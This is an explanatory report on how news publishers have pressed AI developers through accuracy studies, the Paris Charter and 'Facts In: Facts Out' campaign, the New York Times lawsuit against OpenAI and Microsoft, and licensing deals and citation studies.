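NPR, the American public radio network that took part in the 2025 study, worked with NewsGuard on questions about falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgment,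 sometimes in ways that lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Factual errors have probably become less common since mid-2025, but these tests used different questions and cannot show by how much.

### The Paris Charter and "Facts In: Facts Out"

Reporters Without Borders had tried to set common standards before either study. In 2023 it convened a commission of 32 people from 20 countries, chaired by the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa. That November, the commission published the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which has ten principles. Most of them apply to newsrooms, which should keep people in charge of editorial decisions, take responsibility for everything they publish, and separate authentic material from synthetic material. The last principle applies to AI companies, which should credit sources, respect intellectual property and pay rights holders. But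 the charter was an agreement among journalists and press organizations, and it did not bind AI developers.

The EBU and WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, addressed developers more directly in May 2025 with an initiative called News Integrity in the Age of AI. After the October study, they and FIPP, an association of magazine publishers and other media owners, promoted its principles through a campaign named "Facts In: Facts Out". FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* sets out what they want from developers:

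1. Use news content in AI tools only with the originator's permission.
2. Recognize the value of news content when third parties use it.
3. Make the original source of AI-generated material visible and verifiable.
4. Reflect the diversity of the world's news media.
5. Work openly with media organizations on standards of safety, accuracy and transparency.

The campaign took a firmer tone than the original initiative, which had invited technology companies into a formal dialogue in May. The organizers now said the companies "must engage openly". However, the practical instructions were for media organizations, which could endorse the principles by sending in a logo, contacting regulators and using a hashtag. EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025) lists only associations of broadcasters and publishers as endorsers. The claim of support from thousands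 of outlets is based on counting these associations' members. No AI developer seems to have joined since or publicly refused.

Developers had good reason to stay away from the campaign. The broadcasters' studies support the third principle, on sources, and the call for accuracy standards in the fifth, but they did not test permission or payment, the subjects of the first two. A developer that accepted the first principle would also weaken its position in any lawsuit where it argued that it needed no permission. The organizers would probably have had a better chance of persuading developers with a narrower request for accurate attribution and working links, but many of their members also wanted to be paid.

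### The developers' response

When the first study appeared, BBC News chief executive Deborah Turness said that AI companies were "playing with fire", Press Gazette reported. DW, the German international broadcaster, quoted OpenAI's reply that it supported publishers and creators through ChatGPT, which then had 300 million weekly users. OpenAI also said it had worked with partners on the accuracy of citations and would keep improving search results, but it did not promise a specific change in response to the study. Reuters asked the companies for comment on the second study, according to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. No developer seems to have announced a product change in response to that study.

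Along with the second report, the EBU and BBC published a toolkit that describes good answers and classifies the errors, from fabricated links to an overconfident tone. The EBU was also talking to large technology companies on its members' behalf, and it urged national and European regulators to apply existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and the integrity of information. At a United Nations event in July 2026, the EBU was still calling for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies, according to Advanced Television.

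No developer appears to have cited the studies or the campaign as a reason for changing a product. Gemini's answers had fewer inaccuracies and more links after the BBC's first report, but the evidence that the report caused these changes is "timing alone", and a new model is at least as good an explanation. The evidence grade for the Paris Charter and "Facts In: Facts Out" is "none".

The BBC had more success with Apple partly because it could point to a single feature that Apple could switch off. A developer has no equally obvious way to fix errors spread over thousands of answers. By the time a study is ready, the developer can also say that it has a better model. The broadcasters' reviewers sometimes needed several hours to check one answer. The second study came out more than four months after the tests, by which time OpenAI had moved ChatGPT's free users from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In its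 first report, the BBC had suggested that a regulator or research institute might be best placed to run regular evaluations. Such a body would have less of a stake in the results than the broadcasters do, but it would also need a faster method than having journalists check every answer by hand.

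## The New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft

On December 27, 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying millions of its articles to build and run their AI products. Other publishers also sued, and Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan now oversees the main US cases together. In September 2026, both companies and the publishers asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling on the central questions without a trial, but he had not ruled by late November. By then, his court had required OpenAI to keep conversations that ChatGPT users wanted deleted, and OpenAI had added a filter, which it began developing before the suit, to stop its models from reproducing text they were trained on.

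### What the publishers claim

The publishers object to copying at several points, and they could win on one and lose on another.

Their claim about training concerns the copies a developer makes when it collects articles and trains a model on them. If OpenAI trained on the Eastmere Courier's footbridge article, this claim would not depend on anything ChatGPT later wrote. The claim about grounding concerns the new copy that ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot makes when it fetches the article to answer a question.

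The claim about outputs concerns the answers themselves. Copyright covers a writer's wording and arrangement but not the facts, so anyone may report that the council voted 7 to 4. An answer that repeats three paragraphs of the Courier's account of the cracked supports may infringe because it copies the wording.

Contributory infringement is liability for helping someone else infringe. If a user gets ChatGPT to print a paywalled article, the user may be the direct infringer. The publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft are liable too, because they knew about such copying and supplied the means. The publishers also say that OpenAI stripped bylines and copyright notices from articles, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids in some circumstances. OpenAI replies that its software was extracting readable text from web code, and that any lost notices were a side effect.

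Most of the articles came from the open web. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI also obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million *Times* articles published between 1987 and 2007. The collection's license allowed only noncommercial work on language education, research and technology.

### The talks, the suits and the first rulings

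The *Times* and OpenAI had been negotiating a partnership to display *Times* reporting in ChatGPT with attribution. OpenAI said the talks seemed to be going well as late as December 19, 2023, and that it learned of the suit by reading the *Times*. It also said the newspaper had mentioned regurgitation but refused to share examples. The *Times* attached examples to its complaint as Exhibit J. OpenAI accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts to produce them, and was still trying to obtain those prompts in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

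The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued in February 2024. Eight city and regional newspapers, including the *New York Daily News*, the *Chicago Tribune* and the *Denver Post*, sued that April. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones*, sued in June, and Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, sued in April 2025. The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet relied only on the DMCA, and a judge dismissed their case in November 2024 because they had not shown concrete harm.

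The same month, a group of Canadian news organizations that included the *Toronto Star*, the *Globe and Mail* and the public broadcaster CBC sued OpenAI in Ontario. In November 2025, a judge ruled that the Ontario court could hear the case. Canada has no general fair use defense. Its nearest equivalent, fair dealing, applies only to purposes listed in the statute, such as research and news reporting, so a win for OpenAI in New York would not settle the Canadian case.

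Few newsrooms could afford to sue first. The *Times* reported $10.8 million in generative AI litigation costs for 2024 and $4.4 million for the first quarter of 2025. That is little for a company that says it spends close to $2 billion a year on its journalism, but it would exceed the whole budget of many local papers.

On April 4, 2025, Stein let the main copyright claims proceed, including contributory infringement, and rejected OpenAI's argument that some of them were too old. He dismissed several other claims. He also held that a summary does not infringe an article if they share only facts and ideas. This seriously limits news publishers, because most of what an AI assistant takes from a news story is fact. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes OpenAI's later attempt to use the same reasoning against novelists, but Stein let their claims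 over ChatGPT's outputs continue. A novelist invents the plot and characters, so a summary can take protected material without copying any sentences.

Stein dismissed further claims by the *Times* and Ziff Davis on August 6, 2026. OpenAI cites the orders in its timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, as evidence that the suits do not hold up, but does not name the dismissed claims. The disputes over training and grounding survived, since every party argued them a month later. The *Times* filed a third amended complaint on August 21.

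### The dispute over users' conversations

The publishers needed users' conversations with ChatGPT to find out how often it reproduced their articles in ordinary use. In January 2025, they asked the court to make OpenAI preserve those conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymize the chats of people who had requested deletion. According to her later order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Southern District of New York, 2025), OpenAI objected to preserving everything, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

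On May 13, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (Willison, 2025) explained that OpenAI had until then deleted temporary chats and the outputs of paying software developers after 30 days. People outside the lawsuit could no longer count on their deleted conversations being erased. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the publishers' request inappropriate and said it set a bad precedent.

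The parties also fought over how many conversations the publishers could examine. OpenAI says the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion. The publishers later asked for 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes chats that were temporary, deleted or from corporate customers, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. Wang refused on November 7, 2025, and ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample. National Law Review explains that even conversations unrelated to the news could be relevant to fair use, presumably because they show what people use ChatGPT for. Wang considered three safeguards sufficient: the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could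 see the data.

OpenAI (2025) asked Wang in a letter to reconsider, warning that handing over logs before it had finished removing personal details would "drastically exacerbate the privacy risk". The publishers dismissed the privacy argument as a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Wang stood by her order, and Stein upheld it on January 5, 2026, reasoning that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI.

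OpenAI had produced the sample in December, but with 19 billion redactions. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a more readable version a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March 2026, she also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million older conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In a motion for sanctions that July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of misleading the court. OpenAI had said in May 2025 that it had no system for searching a large set of conversations for particular content. The publishers say that by June 2023 OpenAI had collected 78 million conversations with personal details removed, and had built tools to test such collections for regurgitation. They also accuse OpenAI of deleting logs after Wang ordered it to stop. They want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on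 the 20 million conversations and to treat substantial regurgitation as proven.

These are the publishers' allegations, and much of the testimony behind them is redacted. OpenAI had told the court that its internal tests addressed a different question from the one the publishers raised. But Wang had already found that objections "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning of OpenAI's main technical witness, and she had ordered the company to make him available again. No ruling on the sanctions seems to have followed. In September 2026, the publishers therefore sought judgment on their grounding and output claims only against Microsoft, holding back those against OpenAI.

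### Why one side counts 24 passages and the other 10.8 million articles

OpenAI's September motion, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion* (2026), reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations. The publishers say they own more than 10.8 million articles that OpenAI or Microsoft copied. The two figures are compatible because the first counts passages in ChatGPT's output and the second counts articles that went into the companies' systems.

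| What the parties counted | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Articles over which the publishers are suing | 10.8 million |
| Articles that the publishers' experts say OpenAI used in training, according to OpenAI | 6.3 million |
| Verbatim passages that OpenAI's expert found in 20 million conversations | 24 |
| Articles that the publishers' experts got models to reproduce in part, using more than 250 million prompts | Under 2.6% |

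The publishers count the text copied for training because that copying may infringe even if ChatGPT never repeats a word. OpenAI's defense depends on showing that readers do not get the articles from ChatGPT, so it counts the text that ChatGPT produces. The longest passages OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words. When the publishers' experts forced models to reproduce text, they recovered on average less than 4.4% of each affected article.

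The publishers' own searches of real conversations gave rates no higher than OpenAI's, but they object to the sample. They say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected, partly because it had deleted them, and that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. The sample also includes conversations from after OpenAI began filtering outputs.

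Regurgitation would still be rare even if the true rate were ten times as high. At OpenAI's rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim passages, most of them probably short. The missing conversations matter more for grounding, where ChatGPT copies text from websites even if none of it appears in the answer.

### Fair use and the earlier AI rulings

Judges decide whether copying was fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. A use that gives the material a new purpose is "transformative", which favors the defendant. The Supreme Court held in the 2023 *Warhol* case that judges must examine each specific use, so training can be fair use even if grounding is not.

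Three earlier rulings deal with AI training. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of legal points to build a competing, non-generative legal search tool. Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, whose decisions do not bind Stein because his court is in the Second Circuit.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was "transformative—spectacularly so", but he did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated copies. The company settled for $1.5 billion that September. The claim that survived Alsup's ruling was about piracy, although the settlement is often cited as the price of training data.

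Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, on a record he described as thin. He suggested that other authors might win by showing that AI-generated works were flooding their market. In July 2026, he refused to let the plaintiffs appeal early over Meta's downloading of pirated books (Copyhype, 2026).

None of the three rulings dealt with an AI assistant that fetches today's news. The closest binding precedent is the Second Circuit's 2015 decision on Google Books. Google had scanned whole books without permission but showed users only short snippets, and the court ruled that the scanning was fair use.

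### The four factors applied to training and grounding

OpenAI says its purpose in training on articles was to extract patterns of language and facts about the world, and that the resulting models do thousands of things unrelated to news. The publishers answer that ChatGPT delivers news to readers, as their articles do. They also argue that OpenAI had no good reason to take their work, because OpenAI's and Microsoft's own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to learn general patterns. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes this argument from the publishers' opposition of October 23. OpenAI had told the *Times* in 2023 that the paper's content did not contribute meaningfully to training, a claim that was useful in negotiating a price but makes the copying harder to justify.

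OpenAI defends grounding by describing ChatGPT as a research tool that collects facts from several pages and answers in its own words, with links. The publishers have the better argument, because a person who asks whether the Eastmere footbridge is open wants what the Courier's article provides, and ChatGPT has used the article to provide it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a similar view in a brief it asked to file in support of neither side. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the foundation considers training likely fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching pages and reproducing them in answers.

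The nature of the work, one of the fair use factors, helps OpenAI on both training and grounding because copyright protects factual writing less strongly than fiction. OpenAI points to articles with very little expression, such as sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. Long investigations and columns contain much more expression, but they are still published nonfiction.

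**Amount copied.** The publishers stress that OpenAI copied whole articles for training. OpenAI replies that training requires the full text, and that under the Google Books decision, the amount shown to the public matters more than the amount copied internally. For grounding, OpenAI says ChatGPT works from limited excerpts and restricts how many words from one source can appear in an answer. OpenAI also says that more than 96% of the alleged grounding copies were snippets in results from Microsoft's Bing, and that ChatGPT never requested the pages themselves.

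**Effect on the market.** The publishers make three arguments about harm, and the simplest is that people read ChatGPT's answers instead of articles. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, analyzed individual users' data and found that people who started using ChatGPT visited the larger publishers' websites no less often. OpenAI also says that the *Times* has more subscribers than ever, and that over 95% of its articles in the case predate OpenAI.

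The age of the articles is a good argument that training did little harm, since hardly anyone cancels a subscription because a chatbot knows about events from 1975. It is less convincing for grounding, which depends on new articles. The rising subscriptions also prove little, because they might have risen faster without ChatGPT. The publishers say Microsoft's own records show that people click through to their sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing results, but the figures are redacted in the public filing. They also cite an estimate by the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that by June 2025 OpenAI was copying 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with 18 for Google.

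OpenAI argues that copyright does not protect a publisher from losing readers to a source that supplies the same facts. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly about snippets in the Google Books case. But two sentences about a bridge closure may be all that the Courier's reader wanted, which makes them a better substitute for the article than a snippet is for an old book.

The second argument is "market dilution", the theory that Chhabria described in *Kadrey*. Large numbers of AI-written articles may reduce what human journalism can earn, even if none of them copies a human article. The publishers point to "pink slime", low-quality sites that pose as local newspapers. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800. OpenAI objects that copyright has never protected authors from competition by new works that do not infringe.

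Chhabria thought news might be especially vulnerable to this kind of competition. But the publishers need to connect the dilution to the copying of their own articles. The low price of AI-generated text doesn't establish that connection, because a model trained without the *Times* could probably still fill a fake local news site.

The publishers' third argument is that OpenAI's free copying deprives them of licensing revenue in an existing market, since some AI developers already pay for news. But a publisher loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is the question the court has to answer. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licensing fees as harm when the copying was for training. Courts in the Second Circuit have been more willing to count them where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, and every new contract strengthens the publishers' case that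 such a market exists.

OpenAI also has a defense for grounding that does not depend on fair use. In March 2023, it announced how websites could use robots.txt to block ChatGPT's browsing. *Times* employees discussed the announcement on April 1, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block it. OpenAI argues that it could reasonably take the silence as permission. The publishers respond that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they had objected in their terms of use. Even if Stein accepts OpenAI's argument, it covers only copies made before each publisher blocked the browsing.

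### The government's statement and the wait for a ruling

On September 1, 2026, three days before the summary judgment motions, the Trump administration filed a brief supporting OpenAI's position on training. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) called training "exceedingly transformative" and warned that a ruling against OpenAI on this issue would help foreign competitors. It also argued that if training required licenses, only the largest technology companies might be able to afford them, and most of the money would go to old media companies with large archives.

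The government took no position on grounding. It noted that publishers could sell developers access to real-time and paywalled material whatever the court decides about training. Such sales would do little to help a publisher whose main asset is an archive that developers have already copied.

The publishers replied on September 28 that the statement deserved "no weight at all". According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026), they complained that the government had written it before seeing the parties' evidence and had ignored a May 2025 report on AI training by the US Copyright Office. They also said that license fees would be small compared with what AI developers already spend. Stein can disregard the government's view, but it gives him some political cover if he rules for OpenAI.

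On October 30, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs, including the government's, and accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday". In March, the parties had asked for a schedule under which written arguments would end on November 6. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (2026) predicted that this schedule would make a decision in 2026 less likely. As of November 25, OpenAI's list of rulings contained no summary judgment decision.

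If the publishers win on liability, damages will depend heavily on whether each article or each newspaper issue counts as one work. The publishers have asked Stein to rule that each article does. The statutory minimum is normally $750 per work, so the minimum for 6.3 million articles would be about $4.7 billion if all of them qualified. The award could be smaller, because the *Times* and the eight newspapers want judgment now only for close textual matches and would leave the rest to a jury. Even so, the potential sum gives OpenAI a reason to settle that no complaint or published test could have.

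### What changed in ChatGPT

In a companion motion in the book authors' cases, OpenAI (2026) says that it tries to prevent regurgitation by removing duplicate passages from training data, adjusting training to discourage memorization, training models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and checking outputs with a filter as ChatGPT generates them. It had begun removing duplicates by 2019, well before any publisher sued.

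The filter uses a Bloom filter, a compact way to test whether a passage belongs to a set without storing the passages themselves. It starts as a row of *m* zeros. To add a passage, software runs the text through *k* hash functions, each of which converts it into a position in the row, and changes the digits at those positions to ones. To check a passage that ChatGPT is writing, the software calculates its positions the same way. If any position holds a zero, the passage is not in the set. If they all hold ones, it probably is, but other passages may have set those digits by coincidence. With *n* passages in the set, the chance of such a false match is about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k. For example, ten digits per passage and seven hash functions give a rate of about 0.8%.

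OpenAI cannot check every output against all of its training data, so it filled the filter with passages that its tests showed were especially likely to be regurgitated. The filter therefore misses memorized passages that the tests did not find. It also does not block summaries, because a Bloom filter detects only exact matches, and a reworded sentence produces different positions. It would not detect the Courier's article from this morning unless OpenAI had added it. The filter addresses the most embarrassing evidence in the *Times*'s complaint but does not change training or grounding.

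The date OpenAI switched the filter on is less clear. According to the publishers' sanctions motion, work on the problem began in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's launch. Bloomberg Law reports that the 88 million conversations Wang ordered OpenAI to produce predate the filter, and OpenAI had collected 78 million of them by June 2023. ChatGPT must therefore have run without the filter for at least some months. The publishers' motion also describes what OpenAI did with the filter "after OpenAI was sued", but the public version redacts the details.

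Within two weeks of the lawsuit, OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was "working to drive to zero" (Fortune, 2024). It also searched some of its logs for the examples in Exhibit J. The suit may well have led OpenAI to introduce the filter sooner or extend it to more articles. But OpenAI was already working on the problem, and book authors had sued it months before the *Times* did. The only evidence that the *Times* caused the change is its timing. OpenAI still listed the filter among its safeguards in September 2026, so the change seems to have lasted.

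OpenAI had also changed ChatGPT before the suit. In July 2023, it withdrew the browsing feature for almost three months because it could print the full text of a web page on request. The *Times* had complained to OpenAI that spring about the use of its articles, but OpenAI's explanation for the withdrawal mentioned only content owners in general, so the evidence that the *Times* caused it is again "timing alone".

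There is strong evidence that the publishers caused the change in data retention, because Wang ordered it at their request. OpenAI had to keep newly deleted chats for about four and a half months, until September 26, 2025, and then went back to deleting them within 30 days. The publishers wanted evidence for their case and never asked for a lasting change in how ChatGPT stores conversations.

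## Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies

While the *New York Times* was suing OpenAI and Microsoft, it licensed its journalism to Amazon for a reported $20 million or more a year. Many other publishers have signed contracts with AI developers, including Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo*, which had first sued OpenAI. These deals have brought large publishers regular income, unlike the complaints to Apple and the broadcasters' tests. They have changed AI products much less. ChatGPT probably cites OpenAI's partners more often than it otherwise would, but there is little sign that it cites them more accurately.

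### What a publisher can sell

In July 2023, the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI strikes deal with Associated Press to license archive of news stories* (2023). An archive is useful mainly for training. That December, Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild*, *Welt* and Business Insider, sold OpenAI broader rights. The contract lets OpenAI train on Axel Springer's current and archived articles and requires ChatGPT to put links below its summaries of them, according to One Man and His Blog (2023). Axel Springer could still sell the same rights to other developers, Fortune (2023) reported.

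For grounding, publishers typically send new articles to the developer through a direct connection, so the developer does not have to crawl the site. If the Eastmere Courier signed such a contract, ChatGPT could have its footbridge article within minutes, perhaps including text that only subscribers can see. The Courier would want to limit how much of the article ChatGPT may display. The *Guardian*'s deal with OpenAI covers short summaries and extracts with credit, according to Press Gazette's *AI chatbots answers cite narrow range of top newsbrands*.

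Publishers may receive some of their payment as software. When OpenAI (2026) announced its partnership with *Folha* and the web portal UOL, it said they received access to its coding tool, its models and the corporate version of ChatGPT. Software probably costs OpenAI less than the equivalent in cash, and it gives a newsroom a reason to build its own products on OpenAI's technology.

A publisher can also sell a release from legal claims, by promising not to sue over past copying or by dropping a suit it has filed. Because most contracts are secret, outsiders cannot tell how many include such a promise. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that publishers who accept today's terms as final may be giving up much larger claims that courts have yet to decide. Waiting is also risky, because an American publisher's claim over its archive could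 become nearly worthless if Judge Stein rules that training is fair use.

### Fixed fees, payment per use and revenue sharing

Under a fixed fee, the developer pays an agreed sum no matter how often it uses the articles. Under payment per use, the developer pays a publisher whenever the publisher's content informs an answer, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) explains. Revenue sharing, which Perplexity has used in its Publishers Program, gives publishers a percentage of what the developer earns.

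Suppose an AI developer offers the Courier a choice of three contracts. The first pays $15,000 a year, the second pays one cent for each answer that uses the Courier's reporting, and the third pays half of the advertising revenue from those answers. In the first year, the developer's assistant uses the Courier in 1.5 million answers and earns two cents in advertising from each, so each contract would pay $15,000. The table shows what would happen in the second year if one thing changed.

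| Second year | Fixed fee | Payment per use | Revenue sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| The assistant uses the Courier twice as often | $15,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Advertising revenue per answer halves | $15,000 | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| The assistant starts to prefer a competitor, and its use of the Courier falls by two-thirds | $15,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

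The fixed fee protects the Courier when the assistant uses its articles less, but the developer keeps the whole gain when the assistant uses them more. With payment per use or revenue sharing, the Courier has to trust the developer's count. Payment per use also gives the developer a reason to pick a cheaper article about the same event. Revenue sharing ties the price of journalism to what advertisers will pay, and few advertisers want to appear beside an answer about cracked bridge supports.

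Some companies instead charge for each page a crawler copies. Copies are simpler to count, but the price is hard to set because a developer might use one copy to answer a single question and another to train a model. "Not every scrape, not every crawl is equal," Toshit Panigrahi, chief executive of TollBit, which runs a marketplace for such access, told Digiday.

Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace uses a variant of payment per use. Briefly's *WTF is pay per 'demonstrated' value in AI content licensing?* says the marketplace pays publishers based on how much their content contributes to particular queries, so an investigation could earn more than a list of football scores. That would suit the Courier's inspection report. However, Microsoft also makes Copilot, an obvious customer for the marketplace, so a publisher may have to rely on a buyer's own measure of what its work was worth.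 *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) says the marketplace opened with only eight publishers, all invited.

### The main deals and what they reportedly pay

Publishers and AI developers seldom disclose the prices of their licensing deals. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) found publicly reported values for only two of 91 deals with news publishers. The table adds figures from Price, who works for the trade association Digital Content Next, and from Tobitt. All the figures are reported sums rather than amounts taken from published contracts.

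| Publisher | Developer | Reported sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News Corp (2024) | OpenAI | $250 million over five years |
| *New York Times* (2025) | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| People Inc., a magazine publisher | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year |
| News Corp (2026) | Meta | Up to $50 million a year |
| Bennett, Coleman and Co, publisher of the *Times of India* (2026) | OpenAI | About $5 million a year |
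| Indian Express Group (2026) | OpenAI | $3 million a year |

News Corp could receive up to $100 million a year from two AI developers. Amazon pays the *New York Times* about 1% of what the newspaper says it spends on journalism, but roughly twice what the newspaper spent on AI litigation in 2024. Bennett, Coleman, the publisher of the *Times of India*, is one of India's two largest newspaper groups, but OpenAI reportedly pays it about a tenth of what it pays News Corp.

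In 2026, AI companies that had signed few or no contracts with publishers began to sign more. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* could confirm only one Google deal as of March, with AP. By early November, Google had also signed with *Folha*, CNN and Reach, the British owner of the *Mirror*. CNN was suing Perplexity at the time. According to White's press summary in *Pay Us for Our Content* (2026), the Belgian site DaarDaar reported that the newspaper group Mediahuis had secretly agreed to a €40 million deal with Google. Microsoft signed its first news deal in the Asia-Pacific region, with Australia's Nine Entertainment.

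Anthropic had long relied on fair use and paid no news publisher. It signed its first news licensing deal, with AP, in November 2026, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan links the change to election night, when an assistant needs live results that no archive contains. At the end of that month, Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and the *New Yorker*, became the latest large publisher to sign with Meta, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

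### How Folha's lawsuit became a contract

*Folha* sued OpenAI in São Paulo in 2025. According to MediaPost's *Brazilian Newspaper Files Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, the newspaper's main complaints were that OpenAI built its products on journalism it had not paid for, got around the newspaper's technical barriers every day, and reproduced full articles on the day of publication. *Folha* called this unfair competition as well as unauthorized use. It wanted OpenAI to stop collecting and using its content without permission and payment.

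On May 25, 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with *Folha* and UOL, its first with news organizations in Brazil. The publishers supply news in real time, and ChatGPT shows summaries with links. LatAm Journalism Review's *OpenAI signs first Brazilian content licensing deals with Folha and UOL* reported that the agreement ended the lawsuit, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. The companies did not disclose the price.

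A publisher that sues can offer to drop its case as part of a licensing deal, and the developer will pay to avoid the risk of losing. *Folha* had sued OpenAI before becoming its first partner in Brazil, and a loss for OpenAI could have encouraged other Brazilian publishers to sue. The lawsuit probably improved *Folha*'s negotiating position, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to sign and might have done so anyway. Brazil is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, with more than 50 million monthly users, and *Folha* had announced a separate deal with Google shortly before.

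The settlement also left the legal question open. *Folha* got a contract, but other Brazilian publishers got neither payment nor a ruling they could use. If ChatGPT had been reproducing whole articles, a switch to summaries would change the product for users, but nobody seems to have tested whether that change happened.

Suing does not reliably lead to a licensing deal. By December 2026, the *New York Times* had been in court with OpenAI for nearly three years, although Rob Kelly, who tracks such deals, thinks OpenAI may settle, according to The Media Copilot. More than 30 US local newspaper companies, with about 400 titles, have also sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Other publishers, including USA Today Co, the *Seattle Times* and *Newsday*, have sued OpenAI alone. Some of these publishers may well want a deal like *Folha*'s, but OpenAI gains less by settling with any one publisher as more of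 them sue.

### Whether licensed articles are cited more accurately

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism in March 2025, tested how accurately eight AI search tools identify news articles. Researchers gave each tool excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article among the first three results, but the AI tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries.

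Licensing deals did not guarantee correct citations. Hearst's deal with OpenAI covers its newspaper the *San Francisco Chronicle*, which also allows OpenAI's search crawler, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the paper and did not link to the article. Perplexity Pro cited copies on other websites for three of ten articles from the *Texas Tribune*, a Perplexity partner. *Time*, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified best. Its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said accurate display was the intention but the companies had not committed to perfect accuracy.

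The test would not have detected a modest benefit from licensing. The researchers submitted each excerpt only once per tool, and the publishers differed in many ways besides their contracts. Few people use an assistant to identify a pasted excerpt, and the products have changed a lot since early 2025. But no newer study seems to have compared the accuracy of citations to licensed and unlicensed publishers.

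An assistant can also answer correctly without citing the original reporting. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Grok 4 cited BBC articles 28.5% of the time, GPT-5 0.2% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never. The study suggests that Grok's developer may be less careful about publishers' restrictions. Most of the models reached their correct answers through secondary sources, which weakens the original publisher's position when it seeks a licensing deal.

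### Whether ChatGPT favors OpenAI's partners

There is better evidence that licensing affects how often ChatGPT cites a publisher. OtterlyAI and PressRanger, which sell software to public relations and marketing teams, analyzed 129.3 million citations from June 2026. On ChatGPT, cited pages from OpenAI partners received an average of 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from news publishers with no deal. But OpenAI could simply be signing deals with publishers that assistants would cite often anyway.

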